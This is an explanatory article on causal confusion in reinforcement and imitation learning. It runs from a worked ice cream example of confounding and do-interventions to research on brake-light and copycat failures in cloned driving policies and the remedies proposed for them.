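# Causal confusion in reinforcement learning agents: why acting in an environment changes what a model should learn

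## Predicting and acting: the example of shorts and ice cream

Causal confusion, sometimes called causal misidentification, occurs when a machine-learning model is wrong about what causes what in its environment, and so relies on correlations that fail when someone acts. It is studied mainly in reinforcement learning and imitation learning, which train programs, called agents, to choose actions. A program that only forecasts can often ignore causes, because any correlation that holds steady is good enough for a forecast. But if an agent acts on a correlation that isn't causal, the action may achieve nothing or may break the correlation.

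Suppose a person wears shorts and buys ice cream on sunny days. A model receives a daily record of the person's clothes and purchases, but not of the weather. It can predict quite well whether the person will buy ice cream today by checking whether they are wearing shorts. Now suppose the model's task is to sell ice cream by suggesting what the person should wear. Suggesting shorts won't increase sales, because the person wore shorts and bought ice cream only in response to the sun.

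Some numbers make this exact. Suppose the sun shines on half of all days. The person wears shorts on 90% of sunny days and on 10% of the others, and buys ice cream on 80% of sunny days and 10% of the others, whatever the clothes. (In life, shorts might have a slight effect, perhaps even a negative one, since somebody in shorts is already cooler. The example sets it at zero.) Over 1,000 days the counts come out like this:

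| Weather | Days in shorts | Ice creams on those days | Days in other clothes | Ice creams on those days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 450 | 360 | 50 | 40 |
| Not sunny | 50 | 5 | 450 | 45 |
| All days | 500 | 365 | 500 | 85 |

Without weather data, the model can learn only from the bottom row, which gives two conditional probabilities. A conditional probability, P(Y | X), is how likely Y is given that X happened. Here, P(ice cream | shorts) = 365/500 = 0.73 and P(ice cream | no shorts) = 85/500 = 0.17. Treating clothes as evidence about the weather gives the same figures. Of the 500 days in shorts, 450 were sunny, so the chance of sun given shorts is 0.9, and the chance of ice cream is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. On days without shorts, the chance of sun is 0.1, and the chance of ice cream is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17.

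For a forecaster, 0.73 is the right answer on shorts days. Suppose we score each forecast by its squared difference from the outcome (1 for a purchase, 0 for none). A forecaster who ignores clothes and always says 0.45, the overall purchase rate, has an average error of about 0.248. One who says 0.73 on shorts days and 0.17 on other days has an average error of about 0.169, the lowest possible using clothes alone. Training that minimises prediction error therefore moves a model towards 0.73. But a person or program would be wrong to treat 0.73 as the probability that someone will make a purchase if put in shorts.

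### Setting a variable instead of observing it

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) explain the difference with another ice cream example in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of an introductory textbook. Ice cream sales rise and fall with violent crime because both go up in hot weather, but closing every ice cream shop would not reduce violent crime. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at the cases where it has a certain value, while intervening means fixing its value, which changes the system. Statisticians write an intervention with the do-operator, so P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if somebody sets X to x from outside, regardless of what usually causes X. This interventional probability describes the whole population if everybody had X = x, whereas the conditional probability P(Y | X = x) describes only the members who happen to have that value.

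A causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect, shows why observing shorts and intervening on shorts give different probabilities of ice cream. In the shorts example, one arrow runs from weather to shorts and another from weather to ice cream, but none joins shorts to ice cream. Shorts and ice cream still correlate because weather is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. Intervening on shorts deletes every arrow pointing into shorts and leaves the other arrows as they were. If someone hands the person a pair of shorts to wear each morning, whatever the weather, the weather no longer affects the clothes. Nothing then connects clothes with ice cream, and the person buys ice cream at the overall rate, so P(ice cream | do(shorts)) = P(ice cream | do(no shorts)) = 0.45.

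A seller who expected the 0.73 purchase rate to hold when shorts were enforced would predict 730 sales in 1,000 days, up from 450, but sales would stay at 450. The correlation would also weaken. If the seller talks the person into shorts on a random half of days and leaves the choice free on the rest, the purchase rate on shorts days drops from 0.73 to about 0.54, because many of those days are now grey.

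Must one hand out the shorts to find the 0.45? Not if the record includes the weather and the graph is right. Pearl and colleagues derive the answer from what the surgery leaves untouched. Let P_m stand for probabilities in the cut graph. Deleting the arrow from weather to shorts does not alter how often the sun shines, so P_m(z) = P(z), where z is the weather. Nor does it alter how purchases respond to weather and clothes together, so P_m(y | x, z) = P(y | x, z). And in the cut graph clothes and weather are independent, which means that P_m(z | x) is just P(z). Putting these together:

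P(y | do(x)) = P_m(y | x)
= Σ_z P_m(y | x, z) P_m(z | x)
= Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The last line is the adjustment formula, which uses only quantities that can be estimated from passively recorded data. For shorts it gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45. The ordinary conditional probability, Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x), differs only in its weights. It weights sunny days by how common they are among shorts days (0.9), while the adjustment formula weights them by how common they are among all days (0.5).

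An equivalent version divides each joint probability by the chance of the action in that weather: P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(x, y, z) / P(x | z). This gives 0.36/0.9 + 0.005/0.1, again 0.45. The person wears shorts on only one grey day in ten, so each of those days counts ten times. This version also shows that the method fails if the person never wore shorts on a grey day. The formula would then divide by zero, and the record would hold no information about what shorts do on such days, however many years it covered.

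In the shorts example, the whole correlation is spurious. More often, an action has some effect, and a confounder distorts the apparent effect, sometimes enough to reverse its sign. In a worked example from the same chapter, 350 of 700 patients take a drug, and 78% of them recover, against 83% of those who don't take it. But recovery is higher with the drug among both men (93% against 87%) and women (73% against 69%). Women recover less often and take the drug far more often, which lowers the drug's overall recovery rate. Weighting the separate rates by the shares of men and women in the whole group gives 83.2% recovery if everyone takes the drug and 78.2% if no one does, an advantage of five percentage points.

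Adjusting for every recorded variable can be a mistake. If the third variable is blood pressure at the end of the study, and the drug works partly by lowering it, then adjusting for blood pressure gives a false estimate of the drug's effect. When the action and outcome have no common cause, the plain conditional probability is correct. In general, a set of variables is suitable for adjustment if it meets the backdoor criterion: none of the variables is an effect of the action, and together they block every path between action and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the action. Applying the criterion requires a causal graph, which is an assumption about the world that the table of counts cannot replace. A randomised experiment removes the need for adjustment. When a coin decides who takes the drug, no arrows point into the action, so the conditional and interventional probabilities are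 equal.

The two probabilities also coincide in the shorts example once the model is given the weather as an input. On a sunny day the chance of ice cream is 0.8 whether a person wears shorts or trousers, and whether they chose the clothes or someone else did. Clothes therefore add no information once the weather is known. The forecaster can leave them out of the calculation, and the average squared error falls to 0.125. The seller learns that changing people's clothes won't sell more ice cream. The same numbers now work for both tasks, so the gap between 0.73 and 0.45 arose entirely because the model could not observe the weather.

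### Policies, rewards and where the data come from

Reinforcement learning describes the seller's problem in general terms. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary at length. An agent acts, its environment responds with a new observation, and a numerical reward measures how good the result was. Here the reward is 1 for each ice cream sold. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. Many methods use the action value, Q(s, a), which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that has the correct action values for the best policy only needs to pick the action with the highest value.

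The action value is defined in terms of *taking* an action, so it is an interventional quantity. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) explain the connection in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. Before the agent arrives, something else determines the action, such as a physician's judgement, a manager's routine or a person's habit of dressing for the weather. Deploying a policy replaces that mechanism with the agent's own rule and leaves all other mechanisms in place, which is the same surgery as before. For a seller who cares only about today's sale and cannot see the sky, both suggestions have an action value of 0.45. A seller who estimates them at 0.73 for shorts and 0.17 for trousers is causally confused.

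For a single reward R, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the two candidates side by side, with u for a hidden variable that influences both the action on record and the reward:

E[R | s, a] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s, a)
E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s)

E is the expected, or average, value. The first line averages over the hidden variable as it was when somebody chose a, and the second averages over it as it is in situation s generally. The two can differ only if P(u | s, a) differs from P(u | s), which means that the choice of a carries information about u that s doesn't already contain. Shorts carry a lot of information about the sky when the model can't observe it (0.9 against 0.5), but they add none when the sky is already part of s.

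In the shorts example, the confused seller only wastes effort, but confusion can also lead an agent to choose the worse action. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with a clinic that offers two treatments to patients whose ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The physicians give treatment 0 to everyone aged 0.8 or older and treatment 1 to everyone younger. Patients recover under treatment 0 if they are younger than 0.4, and under treatment 1 only if they are younger than 0.4 − Δ, where Δ is between 0 and 0.4. Treatment 0 is therefore never worse and sometimes better. If Δ is 0.1, the clinic's records show that 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 recover and nobody on treatment 0 does, because they are all 0.8 or older. An agent that relied on these rates would choose treatment 1, even though 40% of patients would recover if everyone got treatment 0 and only 30% if everyone got treatment 1.

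Adding age to the records would not help this agent, because no old patient ever had treatment 1 and no young patient ever had treatment 0, which causes the division by zero described above. The agent would need either an assumption about how the treatments work or data from patients who tried the treatment their age group had not received.

Whether the learner itself can try things is the main difference between the common ways of training an agent. In online reinforcement learning it can: it acts, observes what follows and adjusts its policy. A simple scheme is to take the action that currently looks best on most occasions and a random one on the rest. The random choices amount to a small randomised experiment. Suppose a seller suggests shorts or trousers by coin toss for 100 days, and the person always complies. The seller would then have an estimate of the difference in sales with a standard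 error of about 0.1, quite enough to rule out the 0.56 that the passive record suggests. (Online learners can still become confused, but by other routes.)

Offline reinforcement learning also aims to maximize reward, but the agent learns from a fixed record of another policy's actions and their outcomes, and never acts during training. This is useful where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive, as in medicine. Murphy calls it fundamentally more limited than online learning, because the agent cannot explore the consequences of its own actions. The clinic example is an offline problem, and shows what can go wrong when the record leaves out the reason for a decision.

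Behavioural cloning trains a policy without rewards. It uses supervised learning on recordings of a demonstrator, typically a human expert, to predict the demonstrator's action from the recorded observations. The training fits the conditional probability of the action given the observation. When the policy is deployed, its predictions become actions. Cloning takes few resources and often works well enough, but it is also the clearest case of using a model trained to predict as an agent.

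A supervised model that does well on held-out data can be expected to do well in use, provided that the new situations resemble the old. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift. Some shifts come from outside. If the person moves to a town where the sun shines on one day in five, the probability of ice cream given shorts is about 0.58, and a model that still forecasts 0.73 will be too high. But an agent also causes shifts through its own actions. A cloned driver that steers a little differently from the human ends up in positions on the road that the human never visited. When the seller got the customer to wear shorts on a random half of days, the probability of ice cream given shorts fell from 0.73 to 0.54, though the climate had not changed. A passive forecaster may never encounter a shift, but an agent whose policy differs from the one that produced its training data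 will usually cause one.

### Three ways of being confused

The shorts are what the literature calls a nuisance feature, an input that correlates with the right action or with the reward but does not cause it. The remedy depends on how the correlation arises.

One is a hidden common cause, such as the weather, or age at the clinic. The learner needs a variable that was not recorded. A longer record of the same kind would still lack it, and would only make the estimate of 0.73 more precise. This is one reason some researchers doubt that ever larger passive datasets will cure causal confusion. Recording the missing variable helps, provided that every action occurs at each of its values. The alternative is to randomise the action.

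A model can also mistake an effect for a cause. Suppose the record notes each evening whether there is an ice cream wrapper in the bin. The wrapper predicts a purchase much better than shorts do, and better even than sunshine. But a seller who drops wrappers into bins will sell no more ice cream, because wrappers result from purchases and placing them by hand breaks that link. Recording the weather does not solve the problem, because on a sunny day the wrapper is still the best predictor of a purchase. A learner with more inputs may therefore do worse than one with fewer. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a driving model trained by imitation that brakes when the dashboard brake light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking. Knowing the order of events helps, as does removing the misleading input.

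Or the feature may only have coincided with the cause in training. Suppose the record covers six weeks in which the sun shone every weekend and on no other days, and the model receives both the weather and the day of the week. The true cause is among the inputs, but "weekend" and "sunny" pick out the same days, so a rule based on either fits the record equally well. Testing on more days from those six weeks would not reveal which rule the model had learned, but testing on a sunny Wednesday would. da Costa Cunha and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car trained in sunny California, where blue skies go together with safe driving, although the colour of the sky does not make a road safe. More data will resolve this kind of confusion if they are varied enough to separate the feature from the cause, which for the car would mean including some safe driving under grey skies.

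## A cloned driver that brakes because the brake light is on

In a thought experiment, De Haan and colleagues compare two driving models with the same architecture, cloned from the same demonstrations. Model A's input image shows the windshield and the dashboard, and model B gets the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training error, but on the road B drives well and A does not, because A brakes in response to the dashboard's brake light. Extra information also hurt performance in real training runs.

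In an invented example, ten pedestrians cross the road during 1,000 frames of human driving, each for 20 frames, and the brake light goes on and off one frame after the driver presses and releases the brake. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong for one frame when each braking starts and one frame after it ends, so it makes 20 errors and agrees with the driver on 98% of frames. A pedestrian is harder to detect than a lamp, so suppose the network misjudges whether someone is in the road on 3% of frames. The rule "brake for pedestrians" then agrees with the driver on only 97%. Training therefore favours the light rule, and so does a test on fresh recordings of the same driver. But a car following the light rule sets off with its light off, and only braking can turn the light on, so the car never brakes.

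### How the past confounds the present

Let X^t be the list of inputs at time t (pedestrian, light and so on) and A^t the expert's action. Some inputs cause the action, so the causal graph has arrows from them to A^t. The others are nuisance features and have no such arrow. The previous inputs and the previous action, Z^t = [X^(t−1), A^(t−1)], have arrows to the present inputs, which makes Z^t a confounder, like the weather in the ice cream example. A pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago made the driver brake, and the braking lit the lamp. The same pedestrian is probably still there, so the driver is still braking. The lamp and the present braking therefore correlate, although neither causes the other. (The lamp is an effect of braking, but of the braking one step earlier.)

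When the cloned policy drives, the previous action comes from the policy instead of the expert. This changes the distribution of Z^t, and therefore the correlation between the brake light and the right action. The true causes still affect the right action in the same way, since a driver would brake for a pedestrian however the car got there. Held-out recordings cannot reveal the fault because the expert was driving in those too, so the brake light predicts braking as well as it did in training.

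To keep working after the change, a policy must match the interventional probability P(A^t | do(X^t)), which is the probability of the expert's action when the inputs are set from outside. For example, if a mechanic switches the brake light on while the road is empty, the expert driver will not brake. De Haan and colleagues prove that a learner that matches this probability for all inputs must have the correct set of causes. The proof assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent in the data only where the causal graph implies it.

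An algorithm cannot always find the causes from the recordings alone. The standard test checks whether an input still carries information about the action once the past is known. In MountainCar, a simple task in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and a nuisance feature carried 0.654. Given the past, the three figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so under this test, none of the inputs would count as a cause. The car's position and speed follow exactly from its previous position, speed and action, so they add no information once those are known. The test relies on faithfulness, the assumption that a direct cause and its effect stay statistically dependent whatever else is known. This assumption fails wherever a cause is a deterministic function of the past, which is common in control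 tasks, and the learner then has to intervene to find the causes.

### Tests with the previous action in view

De Haan and colleagues gave cloned policies the expert's previous action as an extra input, which played the role of the brake light. They used MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The previous action was a number in the first two tasks and a symbol printed on the screen in the games. Control policies received random noise instead of the number in the first two tasks, and the unaltered screen in the games. Both groups had identical networks and learned from the same demonstrations, which came from experts trained by reinforcement learning.

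The control policies approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. The policies with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely. Yet all of them predicted the expert's held-out actions almost perfectly. In Pong, the policy that could see the previous action had lower held-out error than the control policy but earned less reward.

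Nobody prints the previous action on a real windshield, so the paper also reproduces results from a less artificial setting. Dequan Wang and others had cloned drivers in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without a record of the car's past positions:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
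| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. For discrete choices a true perplexity cannot fall below 1, so these figures may be logarithms. The policy with history predicted the expert better but drove only about half as far as the policy without it. The collision counts are also worse for the policy with history, though they vary too much to be conclusive on their own. This gap remained even though the training data included deliberate perturbations of the expert's driving to show the policy how to recover from mistakes.

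### Searching for the right inputs

If the recordings cannot show which inputs matter, a learner can train a policy for every possible set of relevant inputs and then test the policies. De Haan and colleagues do this in two steps.

The first is to train a single network that contains all the candidate policies. A mask G has one binary entry per input, 1 to keep the input and 0 to hide it. With n inputs there are 2^n masks, and each is a hypothesis about what causes the expert's actions. For the pedestrian and the lamp there are four: use both, use either one alone, or use neither. During training, the program draws masks at random and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the masked inputs together with the mask itself:

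π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, which sets hidden inputs to zero. The network also receives G so that it can distinguish a real reading of zero from a hidden input. After training, choosing a mask selects a policy.

The second step intervenes to find the right mask. In one version, the learner picks a mask, runs the corresponding policy for an episode and records the total reward. It then fits a linear regression of reward on the mask entries, which gives each input a weight w_i that is positive if using the input tends to raise the reward and negative if it tends to lower it. The learner draws new masks G with probability proportional to exp(⟨w, G⟩), which favors masks with higher predicted reward, and finally keeps the most probable one. In the driving example, episodes that relied on the brake light would earn less reward, so its weight would fall. The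 regression also makes the search manageable, because Hopper's 14 inputs give 16,384 possible masks but only 14 weights to estimate. However, it assumes that each input affects the reward independently of the others.

The other version uses the expert's answers instead of rewards. The learner drives with a mixture of the masked policies and picks out the situations in which they disagree most, such as when a pedestrian is ahead and the brake light is off. It asks the expert what to do in those situations, then chooses the mask whose policy best agrees with the answers.

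DAgger, the most widely used remedy for distribution shift in imitation learning, also queries the expert, but doesn't search over causes. The learner runs its current policy, the expert labels the resulting situations with the correct actions, and the learner retrains on the enlarged data and repeats. This breaks the false correlation, because a policy that fails to brake will produce many frames with a pedestrian ahead and the lamp off, all labelled "brake". However, DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to match a policy trained without the nuisance input. The masked search earned more reward than DAgger with far fewer queries, although it closed only part of the gap to that policy.

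Running the policies worked better than asking the expert. On MountainCar and Hopper, the search recovered the true causes and came close to the control policies' reward within tens of episodes. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until its behaviour when acting resembles the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do the same on Hopper. The extra input made no significant difference to GAIL's results, as expected, since GAIL is trained by comparing the learner's own behaviour with the expert's. But GAIL never did better than chance in the Atari games.

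The method is limited because masking relies on each input standing for one thing, whereas a pixel in a video game can belong to the ball at one moment and the background at the next. For the games, another network therefore first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers meant to capture separate features. The compression alone lowered reward somewhat. With the compressed inputs, the search raised reward to the level of the control policies in Pong and UpNDown and improved it in Enduro. When the experimenters randomly rotated MountainCar's three inputs, so that every number mixed causes with the nuisance feature, reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

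Expert queries failed completely on the Atari games. The proposed explanation is that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward, because a policy can match most of the expert's answers and still miss the ball. The remaining option is trial episodes, which require letting a possibly confused policy act and having some way to score it. This is easy in a simulator, but cloning from recordings was supposed to avoid doing it with a real car.

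### Copycats and cars that will not restart

In all of these tests, researchers deliberately included the previous action as the misleading input. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that a policy will often infer the previous action from its observations. A single camera frame does not show how fast other cars are moving, so engineers naturally give the policy several frames. But two successive frames also reveal what the driver has just done. Since drivers mostly continue what they were doing, the policy can score well by repeating the last action, which is known as the copycat problem.

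One example is a car that waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. The correct action is "brake" on every frame until the light changes, then "throttle". A policy that repeats the previous correct action is wrong only once, at the change. If it drove the car itself, it would never set off, because its previous action would always be "brake". A higher frame rate makes copying score better in training. In a ten-second clip with one change, copying is right on 95% of frames at two frames per second and on 99.5% at twenty.

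The problem arises when the expert's successive actions correlate strongly and the policy can recover past actions from its inputs. To detect it, Wen and colleagues cloned policies from pairs of frames in six simulated robot tasks, then trained a second network to predict each action from the nine before it. In every task, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a simulated humanoid, the second network's mean squared error was 0.693 on the expert's actions and 0.018 on the clone's. For a running robot called HalfCheetah, the errors were 0.098 and 0.030. The more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the less reward it tended to earn. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah clones never started to move.

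Ordinary overfitting does not explain this. An overfitted model does well on its training data and badly on new data from the same source, whereas a policy that sees several frames predicts new expert data better than one that sees a single frame, but drives worse. Earlier researchers had often found that a single frame gave the best driving, even though extra frames show the speed of other cars, because those frames also give the policy a shortcut for predicting the expert's actions.

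Their remedy keeps the frames and tries to remove the shortcut. An encoder network turns the frames into a summary e_t, from which the policy chooses an action. An adversary network learns to predict the previous action from the summary, and the encoder learns to make that prediction difficult. The previous action usually matches the correct present one, so deleting all information about it would also delete information the policy needs. The adversary therefore also receives the correct present action, a_t. The encoder then removes only the information about the previous action that a_t does not already provide, which amounts to maximising the uncertainty H(a_(t−1) | e_t, a_t). A further penalty discourages the encoder from passing on more information than the policy needs. The method improved performance in a range of partially observed tasks and, unlike the search over masks, needed only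 the recordings. However, the designer must know in advance that the previous action is the source of the shortcut.

Cloned driving policies have a related fault, called the inertia problem. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a camera image and the car's current speed. In the recordings, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary in the next frame, because most of a stop is spent waiting. The policies learned to associate low speed with no acceleration, so they stopped too often and had trouble setting off again.

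Speed is a harder case than the brake light, because a policy needs the current speed to determine whether to accelerate or brake to reach the right one. Codevilla and colleagues therefore kept speed as an input, but also trained the part of the network that processes the image to predict the car's speed. This encourages the network to use visible signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free road, curves and traffic lights, and reduces its dependence on the speed input.

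Inertia has persisted in later work. According to *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), it is a problem especially for models that observe their own state, because each added variable, such as speed or the last command, creates more combinations that the training data covers only sparsely. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) warns that speeding the car up to overcome inertia can cause collisions, and therefore treats the two problems together.

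### Telling the model what matters

Most recent remedies supply knowledge about causes from outside, so the learner doesn't have to search for it. One source is where the demonstrator looks. For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded people's gaze while they played 15 Atari games and drove in CARLA. Their program turns each gaze point into a soft spot on a mask, with fainter spots for where the person looked just before and after. Training then minimises the usual cloning error plus a penalty for any mismatch between the mask and the regions of the image where the network is most active. The trained policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

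They tested it with the previous action printed on the screen, as in the 2019 experiments. In the game Q*bert, the printed action cut the score of plain cloning from 8,646 to 3,597, and training with gaze raised it to 5,840. Over all 15 games, gaze raised scores an average of 27.1% over plain cloning with the printed action and 13.0% without it, though a few games showed no gain. In CARLA, the driving score, a percentage that combines progress with safety, rose by 8.2 points on familiar routes and 8.5 on new ones.

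Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that the method does not address the copycat problem. Gaze can mark a symbol in the corner as irrelevant because no player needs to look at it. But a policy can also infer the previous action from how the road and the other cars shift between frames, and gaze can't mark these as irrelevant because a good driver watches them.

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can replace the eye tracker. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives such a model frames from a demonstration, along with the expert's action, and asks which objects mattered for that action. Training then penalises network activity elsewhere in the image. In CARLA, this raised the driving score from 47.83 to 62.36 on familiar routes and from 12.20 to 30.17 on new ones. When the images also included a red circle imitating a brake light and arrows showing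 the previous steering and throttle, the method scored only 44.73 on familiar routes and 26.76 on new ones. It was still the best of the methods compared, but the icons had lowered its score on familiar routes by more than 17 points, so the guidance weakens the shortcut without removing it.

They then trained a real robot arm to lift a carrot or pull a pot, with 100 demonstrations per setup, and put irrelevant objects in the background of some setups. Each cell gives successes in ten attempts:

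| Task | Plain cloning | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Lift carrot | 5 | 7 |
| Lift carrot, distracting objects | 1 | 7 |
| Pull pot | 2 | 8 |
| Pull pot, distracting objects | 0 | 6 |

Ten attempts is a small sample, but the difference in results when distracting objects are present is large. The method depends on the vision-language model correctly identifying what matters. The model does this once for each stretch of video in which the same objects stay in view, so it may overlook a pedestrian who is standing on the pavement in the first frame and then steps into the road.

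*CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead returns to the adjustment formula, Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z). It treats the driving context (the kind of junction, or which objects tend to appear together) as an unrecorded confounder, z. The method runs an existing driving model over the training data and sorts its internal representations into ten clusters for objects, three for map features and six for other road users. These clusters stand in for the values of z, and added modules use them to subtract the part of each representation that the context alone would predict.

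To see how far the planner relied on the car's own speed, they falsified the speed input and measured how far the planned path strayed from the human driver's. With the speed set to zero, the error rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres for the small baseline model and from 0.54 to 4.80 metres for their own, about ninefold in both cases. With the speed set to an unrealistic 100 metres per second, the models differed more clearly, with errors of 18.31 metres for the baseline and 6.01 for their own. A planner should take its speed into account, so the test cannot separate legitimate use of speed from confusion. When the models drove in a simulator that responded to their actions, the driving score rose from 42.73 to 49.83. The best method in the comparison, which was designed for that kind of test, scored 74.22. The formula guarantees a correct answer only for a set of variables that blocks the false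 paths, and nothing ensures that clusters found in a confused model's representations will do so.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, look for causal confusion in a trained planner without changing the model. They remove one detected object at a time and measure how much the planned path changes. They then use the scene's geometry to compute whether the object could matter, based on whether it is in or near the car's path, how soon the two could collide, and what kind of object it is. An object that strongly influences the plan but has no physical relevance to it counts as a false cue.

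The test of the method used 400 artificial scenes and a mock planner with two planted faults: it braked for mailboxes everywhere, and for billboards in sunny weather. Selecting objects by influence alone found 92% of the false cues, but only 34% of the objects it flagged were false cues. The rest were mostly things that any driver should respond to. Adding the physical test raised that share to 95% while still finding 89% of the false cues. A geometric test is well suited to catching faults of this kind, so the figures may overstate how well it works. The method also removes only objects around the car, so it would not detect a planner that relied on the car's own speed.

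On recordings of real traffic, a public planner called SparseDrive did fairly well. On average, objects that could matter influenced its plan 9.5 times as much as objects that could not, although in individual frames an irrelevant object sometimes moved the plan as much as a relevant one. When Guo and colleagues hid the false cues, the standard measure of distance from the human driver's path changed by less than 0.1 metres, so the usual score on recorded driving still barely reflects whether a planner relies on the right things.

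### Does scale cure it?

All of these methods add something to plain cloning. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, suggest that a larger network and more varied data may be enough. They begin with a toy version of the brake light. The input has five parts: whether an obstacle is present, whether the brake was on in the previous step, and three random numbers. The right policy brakes for obstacles and ignores the rest. Obstacles stay for several frames, so the brake light predicts braking well. The training data contain only correct behaviour, and the measure of success is

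c = log p(brake | obstacle, no light) − log p(brake | light, no obstacle).

A policy that brakes with probability 0.9 in the first situation and 0.1 in the second has c ≈ 2.2. One that follows the light with the same confidence has c ≈ −2.2, and a perfect policy has infinite c. Every network with at least one non-linear layer came close to the correct policy, and deeper networks did so faster. A purely linear network made no progress, although a linear rule can solve the task. This is surprising because a linear network trained with the usual loss has no suboptimal local minimum to get stuck in. It may have needed more training.

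For the full-scale test, Yue and colleagues collected more than 8,300 hours of people playing over 40 video games, or about 650 million images paired with keyboard and mouse actions. They trained models of 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on between 6% and 100% of a 7,000-hour subset. The models receive the true previous actions as inputs, the setup most likely to produce copycats. According to the project page, they accept this risk because a model without past actions acts incessantly, while a human player holds a direction for several seconds or pauses to look around.

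Nobody can list the true causes of every key press in a commercial video game, so they measure something more limited. They replace some of the images in a sequence with images from other scenes in the same game, leave the record of actions alone, and see how much the model's prediction changes:

score(f) = Σ_b Σ_c KL( f(o_(b,c), a_(b,c)), f(õ_(b,c), a_(b,c)) )

Here f is the model, o the original images, õ the altered ones and a the past actions. The sums run over sequences b and over evenly spaced points c within them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they are identical. A pure copycat scores zero because its predictions don't depend on the images. The score rose with model size and with the amount of data, except when the data were very scarce (about 30 million frames).

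This is good evidence that larger models trained on more data rely less exclusively on their own past actions. It is much weaker evidence that they have found the right causes, because the score counts any use of the images. Model A in the thought experiment would score well because the dashboard light is part of the image, so swapping the image would change its decision to brake. The project page of Yue and colleagues credits larger models with a superior ability to tell essential cues from distractors, which the score does not measure. A planner can respond to what is in the scene without giving the most weight to what matters. Removing a mailbox changed the plan of Guo and colleagues' mock planner slightly more, on average, than removing a vehicle in its path.

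Yue and colleagues themselves report another weakness of the score. It keeps rising after a model begins to overfit, even as the model's predictions on new data get worse. At some points in training, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 30 million frames scored higher than the same model trained on 500 million. They therefore compare models at the point where each has its lowest test error, which restores the expected order. The score may rise because overfitted models make more confident predictions, and the KL divergence between two predictions that disagree is larger when both are confident.

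Results from actual play are encouraging but uneven. From the smallest model to the largest, hits scored minus hits taken in a simple shooting game were 24, 21, 28 and 37, and average lap times in a hovercraft game were 42, 37, 44 and 37 seconds. In commercial games, the evaluators preferred the largest model; they were members of the research team but did not know which model they were watching. A larger model may perform better for many reasons besides better causal understanding, such as sharper perception. Model design and the amount of data also mattered. The team saw pronounced causal confusion when the main network predicted actions directly and data were scarce, and a separate network for decoding actions helped reduce it. The full dataset also includes DAgger-style corrections, in which a person took over from a policy that had got stuck. These make up less than 1% of the data, but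 they cover the situations that ordinary recordings lack.

Scale can help when the causal policy also has the lowest possible training error, as it does in the toy task. The obstacle there is always visible and the expert always brakes for it, so the correct rule makes no errors, while the light rule makes two per obstacle. A better network only has to find the correct rule. In the invented example of the ten pedestrians, the light rule won because the network misjudged the road on 3% of frames. If a larger network cut that to 1%, "brake for pedestrians" would match the driver on 99% of frames and beat the light rule's 98%. More data help similarly, by supplying more of the rare frames in which the light is on without a pedestrian, or the reverse. That would also explain why some policies in the 2019 experiments overcame the extra input once they had enough demonstrations.

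Whether more data help depends on what they contain. Codevilla and colleagues found that adding demonstrations brought diminishing returns and could even worsen performance in unfamiliar surroundings. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so as a recording grows longer, the routine part can grow faster than the variety. More hours of waiting at red lights would strengthen the correlation between standing still and staying still, but a car learns to set off from the moments when a light turns green. If the inputs omit what the expert reacted to, a network of any size cannot learn the causal rule.

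## An imitator whose expert could see the answer

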